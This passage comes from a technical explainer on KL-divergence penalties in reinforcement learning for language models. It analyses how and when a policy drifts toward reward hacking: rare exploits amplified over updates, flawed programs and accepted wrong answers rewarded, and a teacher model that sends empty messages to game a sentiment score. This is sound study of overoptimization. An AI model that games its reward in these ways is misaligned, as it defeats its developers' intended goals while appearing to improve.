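Suppose we instead solve a single problem with a reference penalty of strength b, maximizing reward − b · KL(π, π_0). By the same derivation, the solution is proportional to π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/b). This is identical to the solution after N updates when b = β/N, so N updates with a penalty of β on each step lead to exactly the same policy as a reference penalty of β/N. At β = 1, a hundred updates are equivalent to a reference penalty of 0.01.

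This procedure is called policy mirror descent, and researchers knew the result before anyone applied it to language models. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues, 2020) showed that penalizing distance from the previous policy makes the new policy depend on the sum of all past estimates of how good each action is. It also classes TRPO as a variant of the scheme. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for language models that start from a pretrained π_0. Moonshot AI used a version of the method to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes that version.

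### An exploit with a probability of one in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, an honest answer with a proxy reward of 0 and an exploit with a proxy reward of 1. The initial policy produces the exploit with probability 0.001. If β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the exploit (its probability divided by that of the honest answer) by e ≈ 2.72.

| Update | Probability of the exploit | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the initial policy (nats) |
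|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.044 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 0.122 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.029 | 6.43 |
| 14 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.90 |

The probability of the exploit passes one half at the seventh update and 99.9% at the fourteenth. No update moves the policy by more than about 0.12 nats, and the divergences of all fourteen updates add up to only 0.5 nats. Yet the final policy's divergence from the initial policy is 6.9 nats, close to that of a policy that always writes the exploit.

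With a fixed reference penalty of β = 1, the best policy writes the exploit 0.27% of the time. More training doesn't change this rate, because the penalty always applies to the total distance from the reference model. At 0.27%, making the exploit slightly more likely would increase the penalty by as much as it increased the reward.

A stronger per-update penalty only delays the outcome. At β = 10, the exploit passes one half at the 70th update instead of the 7th. Starting with a rarer exploit doesn't help much. With the original penalty and an initial probability of one in a million, the exploit would pass one half at the 14th update, since the number of updates depends on the logarithm of the initial probability.

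Huang and colleagues treat this logarithm as an advantage, because in their analysis the reward is correct and the rare response is the right answer to a hard problem. They prove that, with exact updates, the policy's average reward after t updates falls short of the best possible by at most β · ln(C)/t, where C measures how many samples the initial model needs to find a best response. Under a fixed reference penalty, the policy can get close to the best reward only if the penalty is very weak. Their proof doesn't depend on the reward being correct, so if an exploit has the highest proxy reward, the policy will find it at the same rate.

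Vieillard and colleagues show that mirror descent also averages out independent errors, because its policy depends on the sum of past estimates. The method can therefore reach the optimal policy where the same algorithm without the penalty may not. This benefit has the same limitation, because an error present in every estimate remains in the average.

### One term for each kind of limit

The formula extends to training with both limits. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent, which they developed mainly for two-player games such as poker. The "magnet" is a fixed policy that attracts the learner. With π_0 as the magnet, each update maximizes

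reward − β · KL(π, π_0) − c · KL(π, π_old),

where β is now the strength of the reference penalty and c that of the per-update penalty. The solution is

π_new ∝ [π_0^β · π_old^c · exp(r)]^(1/(β + c)).

Training settles where π_new equals π_old. The factors containing c then cancel, which leaves π ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β). Of the two penalties, only the reference penalty affects this final policy, and the per-update penalty affects only how fast training reaches it.

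In the two-response example with β = c = 1, the exploit's log-odds rise by 0.5 in the first update, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. The total rise never exceeds 1, so the exploit's probability never exceeds 0.27%. With c = 10, the policy takes eight updates to cover half of that rise, but the limit is the same. With β = 0, every update adds 1/c to the log-odds, so the total rise has no limit.

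The reference penalty gradually reduces the influence of past rewards on the policy. With β = c = 1, each update halves the influence of every earlier reward. Without the penalty (β = 0), every reward keeps its full influence.

A fixed magnet also keeps the policy from reaching the best reward, even when the reward is correct. *NashDreamer* (2026), which applies the method to games with hidden information, notes that with a fixed magnet the learned strategy always remains somewhat beatable. Its implementation uses PPO-style clipping in place of the per-update term. PPO with a reference penalty is thus an approximate form of magnetic mirror descent, and removing the penalty amounts to setting β = 0. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-term objective of this kind to language models (see the section on moving the reference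 point).

### Where real networks depart from the formula

The exact formula assumes that every update finds the best policy for its objective and that the policy can change each response's probability separately. Vieillard and colleagues state that the first assumption doesn't hold for neural networks. Large language models don't satisfy the second assumption either.

The most important difference between an exact update and an ordinary gradient step is how they affect rare responses. An exact update multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor however rare it is, whereas the effect of a gradient step is proportional to how often the policy writes the response. In the two-response example, with plain gradient steps on the logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities) and a learning rate of 1, the exploit would need about 500 updates to pass a probability of one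 half, compared with seven under the exact formula. GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, which strengthens the push from rare successes, so by the same calculation the exploit would need a little over 30 updates.

With more than two responses, the delay can be much longer. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the initial model writes a best response at least one time in six. During ordinary gradient training, a decent but inferior response gains probability faster and comes to hold most of it. The average reward rises throughout, but the best response becomes exponentially unlikely, and training takes exponentially many steps to recover it. A reference penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy doesn't prevent this.

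A rare exploit could get stuck in the same way, so the formula overstates how reliably training finds one. It better describes a bias such as length. About half the answers in any batch are longer than average, so training can push toward longer answers from the first update without having to discover them.

Incomplete optimization also slows the policy's drift. The exact update requires a normalizing constant that developers can't compute, because it sums over all possible responses. Xu and colleagues examine the shortcut used for the Kimi models, which replaces the constant's logarithm with the average reward. They prove that this is equivalent to adding a second penalty on distance from the old policy. The second penalty punishes large ratios of new to old probability more heavily, and it is strongest when the average reward is low. Suppose 10% of responses get a reward of 1, the rest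 get 0, and β = 0.1. The exact update would raise the 10% to 99.96%, while their formula for the shortcut gives about 75%. The extra penalty still measures distance from π_old, so the policy can continue from 75% in the next batch.

Because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, reinforcing an exploit on one prompt may make it more likely on others where the policy has never tried it, which speeds up the drift. For the same reason, learning to answer other prompts honestly may suppress the exploit.

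Huang and colleagues prove that approximate updates retain nearly the same guarantee as exact ones, provided each lands close enough to its target. The condition is very strict. For fourteen updates and a best response with an initial probability of one in a thousand, each update must come within about 0.00000002 nats of the exact solution. The β/N identity is therefore best read as describing where per-update penalties let a policy go, and it predicts poorly when the policy will get there. Experiments also depart from the identity in a more encouraging way. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that replacing the reference policy during training improved results, as the section on moving the reference point describes.

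### Step size times number of steps

A per-update limit bounds the total distance if the number of updates is fixed. N updates can move the policy at most N steps of length √δ, so its divergence from π_0 is at most about N²δ. With δ = 0.01, keeping the divergence below 10 nats in the worst case means stopping after 31 updates. Allowing 3,900 updates within the same 10 nats would require a δ of about 0.0000007, which would make training extremely slow if the reward were good.

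Choosing when to stop is difficult if developers can see only the proxy reward. In the two-response example, the average proxy reward equals the probability of the exploit. It climbs smoothly from 0.001 to 0.999, as it would if the policy were learning to solve the problem. Stopping after the third update would leave the exploit's probability at 2%, but nothing in the reward curve marks that point. Developers can instead monitor KL(π, π_0) and stop at a chosen value. That rule doesn't need a reference penalty in the objective, but it still limits total drift, and it requires keeping a copy of the initial policy or its probabilities.

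Shrinking the steps can have a similar effect. If the per-update penalty β changes during training, the formula's exponent becomes r(y) multiplied by the sum of 1/β over all updates. If β starts at 1 and doubles with each update, the sum never exceeds 2, and the probability of the exploit in the example never exceeds 0.73%, however long training continues. Ordinary learning-rate schedules shrink the steps much more slowly. If 1/β fell linearly from 1 to 0 over 3,900 updates, the sum would be about 1,950, and a sum of only 7 is enough to raise the exploit's probability above one half.

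## What a penalty on distance from the starting model can guarantee

A reference penalty limits total distance without requiring developers to decide when to stop training. The penalized objective has a best policy at some distance from π_0, and once training reaches that policy, further updates do not change it. How much protection this gives depends on how large the proxy's errors can be and on what π_0 already does.

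### Why training comes to rest

As the section on small updates showed, the policy that maximizes reward − β · KL(π, π_0) is π_0 with every response reweighted according to its reward. Written out with the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, it is

π*(y) = π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where the sum runs over all responses y. If π_0 writes two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the better-scoring one becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. A response that π_0 writes a thousand times less often than another needs a reward advantage of β · ln(1000), or 0.69, to catch up.

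Suppose the reward model in the length example gives 0.01 for each extra token, and π_0's answer lengths are again normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The reweighting raises the mean by 0.01 · 20²/β = 4/β tokens. The average length settles at 140 tokens when β = 0.1, which is within the range that people compared, and at 300 tokens when β = 0.02.

Ziegler and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward of each sampled response, so training uses r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π_0(y)]. As a response becomes more likely, its penalized reward falls. At π* the penalized reward is β · ln Z for every response, so no response has an advantage over any other and the policy stops there. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves more generally that any policy π falls short of the best possible penalized objective by exactly β · KL(π, π*). Every departure from π*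 therefore lowers the objective, even one that raises the proxy reward.

The formula doesn't bound how long training takes to reach π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of π* for a small model by drawing many samples from π_0 and reweighting them. After 2 million training samples, their policies earned clearly less than the best possible reward for their KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. Training takes exponentially long in the problem that Huang and colleagues constructed, where the penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has become exponentially unlikely.

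Some implementations also settle at a different policy. GRPO estimates the penalty from tokens that the old policy sampled, and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this estimate leaves out the probability ratio that should weight each token. Its gradient therefore doesn't generally match the penalized objective. At the first step on a batch, differentiating GRPO's term gives the gradient of KL(π_0, π), the divergence in the opposite order, which penalizes new behavior less. In the earlier example of an honest answer and an exploit, with β = 1, the exploit's probability would settle at about 3.2% instead of 0.27% (ignoring GRPO's rescaling of advantages).

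### Fixing β or fixing a distance

A fixed β sets how much reward the policy must gain for each nat of distance, so the final distance depends on the rewards. If the rewards are bounded, the distance has an upper limit. The optimal policy π* does at least as well as the starting model π_0 on the penalized objective, so its gain in average reward must be at least β · KL(π*, π_0). With rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. Developers often use values near 0.01. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, human ratings were poor at both β = 0 and β = 2, and the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02.

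Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β for summarization, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from π_0, which made them hard to compare. For some other experiments, they chose a target distance and let a feedback controller adjust β after each batch:

error = (KL(π, π_0) − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

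new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error).

With a target of 10 nats, the value used to train a model to continue stories cheerfully, a divergence of 11 nats raises β by 1%, and a divergence of 12 nats or more raises it by 2%. A divergence below the target lowers β, so the controller also pushes a policy that has stayed close to the starting model further away from it.

Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that maximizing reward subject to KL(π, π_0) ≤ Δ gives a resting point of the same form as before, π_0 · exp(r/β)/Z, where β takes whatever value makes the divergence equal Δ. In the length example, a 10-nat target lets the average answer grow by 89 tokens, whether the reward model gives 0.01 or 0.1 per token. With a fixed β, a reward of 0.1 per token would lengthen answers ten times as much as a reward of 0.01. *ARES* (2025) uses a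 controlled penalty of this kind as a budget for how long a model reasons.

Neither version is a hard limit. The controller needs about 35 updates to double β, and the policy can move a long way in that time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with an adaptive controller drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward, and the reward then fell partway through training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used a controller, but discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats because it associated larger divergences with repetitive reward hacking.

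Cohen, Bengio and colleagues had trouble with a fixed β in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Once their policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was "swamped and ignored", and when they raised β enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They then designed a network that cannot exceed a given KL divergence. Lambert reports that common practice has since gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty.

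### From distance to reward error

Call the proxy reward minus the true reward the error, and suppose that it always lies in a range of width B. If the proxy is never more than half a point too high or too low, B = 1. Moving a fraction D of the probability from some responses to others can change the average error by at most B · D. The worst case moves it from the most underrated responses to the most overrated ones. D is the total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that it is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

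change in average error ≤ B · √(KL(π, π_0)/2).

Mroueh applies this inequality to the reward itself, but it holds for any bounded function of the response.

Suppose scores run from 1 to 5, B = 1, and training has raised the average score by 0.5 at a divergence of 0.1 nats. Errors can account for at most 0.22 of the increase, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.28. This bound holds regardless of how the policy found its new responses or whether the errors are independent of quality.

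The bound gives no useful guarantee at distances of 2 nats or more, because at 2 nats it already allows the average error to change by B, the largest change possible. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats, both well within that range.

A better bound holds if large errors are rare among π_0's responses. Suppose the errors are light-tailed, meaning their probabilities fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Precisely, for every number λ, the average of exp(λ · (error − mean error)) over π_0's responses is at most exp(λ²σ²/2).

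To find the worst case, treat the error as if it were the reward. By the closed-form solution, the largest possible value of λ · (increase in average error) − KL is ln Z, and the light-tail condition keeps ln Z at or below λ²σ²/2. Rearranging gives

increase in average error ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, which gives

increase in average error ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π, π_0)).

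With σ = 0.1, a policy 10 nats from π_0 has an average error at most 0.45 higher than π_0's, so the bound is still informative at that distance.

The guarantee covers responses very unlike those that people checked, even though σ describes errors only on π_0's own responses, which developers can sample and rate before training starts. But σ is hard to estimate. A policy that always writes a response that π_0 writes with probability p is at a distance of ln(1/p) nats from π_0, so a limit of 10 nats lets the policy always write something that π_0 writes about once in 22,000 attempts. A check of a few thousand responses would probably miss it.

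### The bound under a per-update limit

The same inequality applies to a per-update limit, with π_old in place of π_0. With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, each update can change the average error by at most √0.005, or about 0.071. Total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality, unlike KL divergence, so the per-update bounds can be added to give a bound of about 0.071 · N after N updates. From the 15th update on, this bound exceeds 1 and no longer rules out any change in the average error.

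The light-tailed bound grows more slowly if σ holds for the responses of every old policy along the way, which nobody has checked. With σ = 0.1, each update would add at most 0.014, and the sum would reach 1 only after 71 updates. But when π_old writes 380-token answers, the next update depends on the reward model's errors on answers of that length, and its small errors on 100-token answers are no evidence about those. Under a reference penalty, σ only has to hold for the responses of π_0, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of updates.

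### When large errors are not rare enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where the light-tail assumption fails. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over π_0's responses, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and, at the same time, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_0.

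Suppose an error above t has probability 1/t³ under π_0, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses once in every thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves like π_0, raises the average proxy reward by at least 1. Its KL divergence from π_0 is only 0.013 nats, because KL divergence weights the logarithm of the millionfold increase by the new probability, which is still only 0.001. The other 99.9% of responses are distributed as before, so the true reward hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, making errors above 1,000 this frequent would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

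In the closed-form solution, a heavy-tailed reward makes the normalizing constant Z infinite for every penalty weight β. The penalized objective then has no maximum for training to converge to.

A bounded reward rules this out, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A checker that returns 0 or 1 already gives a bounded reward, and developers can clip a reward model's scores. But clipping can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would get no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses.

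Existing reward models may not be heavy-tailed. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B, the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so better ones may exist. Even with a heavy-tailed reward, these low-KL policies are only one of many families that score well, and whether training finds them depends on the details of the optimization.

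Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward improves if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Under these conditions, if the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises it without limit. Light tails alone don't guarantee improvement. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models depended on quality.

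Kwa and colleagues give an example of the harm that can result when the error depends on the true reward. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. But nearly all the highest scores belong to responses of middling quality with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average true reward above about 1. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on learned rewards succeeds.

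### Small distances and harmful changes

KL divergence measures how improbable the policy's behavior was under π_0, regardless of how much harm that behavior does. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but targeted change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

For example, suppose π_0 inserts a security flaw into one in a million programs. A policy that inserts the flaw into 1% of programs is only 0.08 nats away from π_0. With β = 0.1, the penalized objective is highest at this rate if the flawed programs score about 0.92 higher than the others. The penalty is also an average over prompts, so a change that adds 20 nats on 1% of prompts raises the average by only 0.2 nats.

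An accident in Ziegler and colleagues' work shows the same thing on a larger scale. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have led to gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still favored natural language. Because raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text for every prompt.

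A stronger penalty would restrain such changes, but it would restrain good ones just as much, because it penalizes a good response that π_0 rarely writes as much as a bad one. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators with a selective penalty, applied to only about 10% of the images in each batch. It selects the images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do, on the theory that the proxy is least reliable for those images. This reduced reward hacking in the paper's experiments without slowing training, but it can't detect an error that all three reward models share.

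### A reference that imitates people

The bounds above concern reward errors on π_0's responses. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to π_0 does not keep a policy's behavior close to what people would do, even though π_0 learned by imitating human text.

A policy that is close in KL divergence to an imitator of people isn't necessarily close to people, even if the imitator is. Suppose people never take some action, and an imperfect imitator takes it with probability 0.001. KL(people, imitator), which imitation training minimizes, is small. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy, people) is infinite because the policy has a nonzero probability of taking that action.

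Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that a policy trained with reinforcement learning can exploit this gap even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximizes a certain reward. No past data can contradict this hypothesis, so the imitator must give it some probability, which depends on how many extra bits a program needs to describe the event and the new behavior.

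Once an event that never happened in the training data occurs, a policy can switch to maximizing the reward, which adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence per extra bit of the event's complexity. More training data rules out only events that have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complex extremely slowly. The safe KL budget therefore hardly grows with the amount of data.

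They tested part of this argument with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a policy that started from the same model played the teacher. The teacher's reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were. The network's design kept the teacher within a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

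With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and each one counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence from the original model came at the beginning, because Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages once the conversation contained a few. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's about 89% of the time.

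A policy within 10 nats of the reference can only do routinely what the reference does at least once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the human behavior that Mixtral imitates. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence of a response or conversation rather than the average per token.

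The theorem is about an idealized imitator that nobody can build, and the experiment confirms only part of the reasoning. Staying silent is a simple policy that earned a high reward, but the theory predicts policies that are simple because they maximize reward, and the experiment didn't show this. The argument also doesn't affect the earlier bounds, which apply to π_0 however poorly it imitates anyone, provided that people rated π_0's own responses.

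Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With high probability, this reference gives zero probability to actions that people never take, and a policy that stays close to it also stays close to what people do. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the policy asks a person for help with the remaining probability. No one has found a practical way to compute such a reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence. They found it worse because, even with a perfect reference, a policy under that limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward.

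### Wrong answers that earn full reward

In the closed-form solution, two responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, exp(r/β), so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under π_0. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply this to a checker that accepts some wrong answers. Suppose π_0 gives the correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise. At β = 0.25, the best penalized policy gives the correct answer 73% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 24% of the time. The ratio of correct to accepted wrong answers is still three to one, and it would be the same at any other β.

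The penalty therefore keeps the exploit from either taking over or disappearing. The exact per-update procedure behind the β/N identity preserves the same ratio at every step, but real training doesn't, because all prompts share the same weights.

Li and colleagues studied the difference in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing from the 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong string. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and wrong strings made up about 13% of its accepted answers.

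In one condition, the checker accepted each wrong string on only one of the 64 problems. Unpenalized training reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong to about 2.5%, because the checker rejected the same string on the other 63 problems, and each rejection made the string less likely on every problem through the shared weights. Accuracy reached 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 kept the wrong share at its original 13% and cut accuracy to 0.821. A wrong share of 13% alone would allow an accuracy of about 0.87, so at least five points of the loss came from answers that the checker rejected but the model kept giving because of the penalty.

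The result reversed when the checker accepted the same wrong string on all 64 problems. Training on these problems then never made the string less likely, and with GRPO its share of accepted answers rose by 66 percentage points. Keeping the initial model's mix of answers would have been much better in this case. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the initial mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

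Developers usually can't tell in advance which case they are in. Even in the condition with 63 rejections, unpenalized training suppressed the wrong strings only at the three smallest of five learning rates and amplified them at the other two. The experimental setup is also far from that of a real language model, because Li and colleagues planted the wrong strings during supervised training and each answer had just two digits.

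## Reward hacking in experiments with clipped updates and no reference penalty

Li and colleagues worked with a tiny model and wrong answers they had planted. Gao and colleagues had already tested ordinary language models in 2022, using PPO's clipped updates and, in most runs, no reference penalty. The rise and fall of their gold score fits the argument so far, but a reference penalty helped less than one would expect from that argument.

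### The gold-model experiments

The gold reward model that stood in for human raters had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and in the main experiments each was trained on 90,000 comparisons. The gold model always labeled the response it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no noise. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

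Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings. Clipping was on in every run, and they set the reference penalty to zero in all but one group of runs. With the scores shifted so that π_0 averaged zero, the results fit the formula

R = d · (α − β_RL · ln d),

where R is the gold score, d is again √KL(π, π_0), and α and β_RL are constants fitted to the data. (β_RL has nothing to do with the penalty strength β.) The formula can't be right very close to π_0, where its slope is infinite, but it describes the rest of the curve well.

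The gold score peaks at ln d = α/β_RL − 1 and returns to zero at ln d = α/β_RL. For any values of the constants, the policy therefore loses its entire gain by the time its distance d from π_0 is e ≈ 2.7 times the distance at the peak. KL divergence is d², so it increases by a factor of about 7.4 between the two points. For example, if α/β_RL were 3, the gold score would peak at 55 nats and return to zero at 403.

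Because the KL divergence grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps in these runs, d grew roughly linearly. If both patterns held throughout, a policy whose gold score peaked at step 1,000 would score no higher than π_0 by about step 2,700. The proxy score would have kept rising, and PPO would have applied its usual clipping to every update.

As proxies got larger, α stayed nearly the same and β_RL fell smoothly, so the policy's gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger KL divergence. Increasing the policy's size to 6 billion parameters left the KL divergence at the peak almost unchanged, though the larger policy gained less because it started out better. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that how far a policy can safely move from the starting model depends mainly on the reward model.

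Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. It samples n responses from π_0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from π_0 is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 nats at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning reached the same improvement, and the same amount of overoptimization, at a far larger KL divergence. Some changes to a policy increase its distance from π_0 without affecting either reward. Knowing what distance is safe for best-of-n is therefore little help in predicting what is safe for PPO.

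### How much data supports how much distance

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance in these experiments. More data improved the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their idealized model, gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a policy at most K nats from π_0 can gain no more than about

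σ · √(2 · min(K, ln M)),

where M is the number of comparisons. (This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.) The part with K has the same form as the light-tailed bound in the previous section. The part with M is a ceiling on what the data can teach, whatever the policy does. Once K exceeds ln M, moving further from π_0 can't bring a better guarantee and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

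Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the amount of data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M). By the formula, 500 times as much data raises that score by only about 40%, and raises the useful distance from the starting model from about 6 nats to about 13. The useful distance is a limit on total drift, so developers couldn't express it as a clipping range.

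Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and approximated the best penalized policy by reweighting π_0's samples with exp(r/β). They leave policy training to future work. PPO uses KL divergence very differently, so the figures of 6 and 13 nats shouldn't be applied to it.

### The penalty as early stopping

In the runs with a reference penalty, Gao and colleagues used a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each and varied the penalty's strength. With stronger penalties, the KL divergence and the gold score both leveled off sooner. But at any given distance from π_0, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, and they compare the effect to early stopping. The proxy score at a given distance was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so they left the penalty out of the other runs.

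The exact formula from the section on small updates predicts the result for the gold score. With or without a reference penalty, training follows the same path of policies proportional to π_0 · exp(s · r), and the penalty only makes it stop at s = 1/β. On this path, the KL divergence from π_0 determines the true reward, so a penalty can't improve the true reward at a given KL divergence.

A penalty that stops training automatically is still useful, because the proxy score doesn't show when the true score has peaked. But this also makes the penalty's weight, β, hard to choose. If β is too small, training settles past the peak, and if it is too large, training settles before reaching it.

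The same formula doesn't explain the proxy scores, which should also have been identical at a given distance. Gao and colleagues also point out that PPO already limits the distance between π_old and the new policy, which makes KL(π, π_0) grow much more slowly if the implementation is well tuned. This indirect effect appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. They write that they do not know why, and the formula doesn't explain it either.

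### Possible explanations

Part of the effect may come from slower drift. A policy that takes smaller steps is closer to π_0 after a fixed number of updates, so it has had less opportunity to overoptimize. A lower learning rate or a shorter run would also keep the policy closer to π_0. Slower drift can't explain a difference between policies at the same distance from π_0, and it is unclear how much of the slowing came from clipping. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, which also used a learned reward model, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss.

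A second possibility is that the penalty makes more of the policy's movement away from π_0 go toward raising the proxy reward. PPO's noisy updates change the policy in many ways that earn no reward, and without a penalty nothing reverses those changes. A reference penalty reverses them because they increase the penalty without increasing the reward. Suppose two policies are both 50 nats from π_0, or about 7.1 on the square-root scale. If half of the unpenalized policy's 50 nats come from useless changes, it has moved only 5 units in the direction that the proxy rewards, while the penalized policy may have moved nearly 7. The penalized policy has then optimized the proxy more at the same KL divergence, which would explain its higher proxy score.

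This explanation also predicts that the penalized policy will have a higher gold score before the peak, where more optimization still helps, and a lower one after it. Gao and colleagues measured no difference. The effect may have been too small to see near the top of the curve, where the gold score changes slowly, but the explanation is at best incomplete.

The comparison between penalized and unpenalized runs depends on what is held fixed. The penalized policy has a higher proxy score at every distance from π_0, so it reaches any given proxy score at a smaller distance. Past the peak in gold score, a smaller distance means a higher gold score. Two runs with the same gold score at 100 nats can therefore have different gold scores at the same proxy score, and the penalized run would then have the higher one, provided the penalty let it reach that proxy score.

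Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their remark about PPO's indirect effect compares an explicit penalty with an implicit one, but they varied only the explicit penalty and report no runs with different clipping ranges. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the opposite rule, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, although training may need more steps to reach that distance. Ackermann and colleagues also found runs with similar proxy scores but different true rewards when they reset the reference policy, as the next section describes.

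### Repeating the experiment with public models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a clipping range of 0.2. They mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. Policies trained against a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which considerably lowered the final gold score. The best final score came with a penalty of 0.01, which was too weak to prevent overoptimization. This is roughly consistent with the penalty working like early stopping, since a run that ends slightly past the peak can score higher than one that ends well before it.

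Experiments by Coste and colleagues also give more direct evidence of why the gold score falls. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In the runs with clean labels, the variance among the five models' scores nearly tripled as the policy was trained to maximize their average. The models scored the responses in their training data similarly, but their scores for the policy's responses diverged as its training continued.

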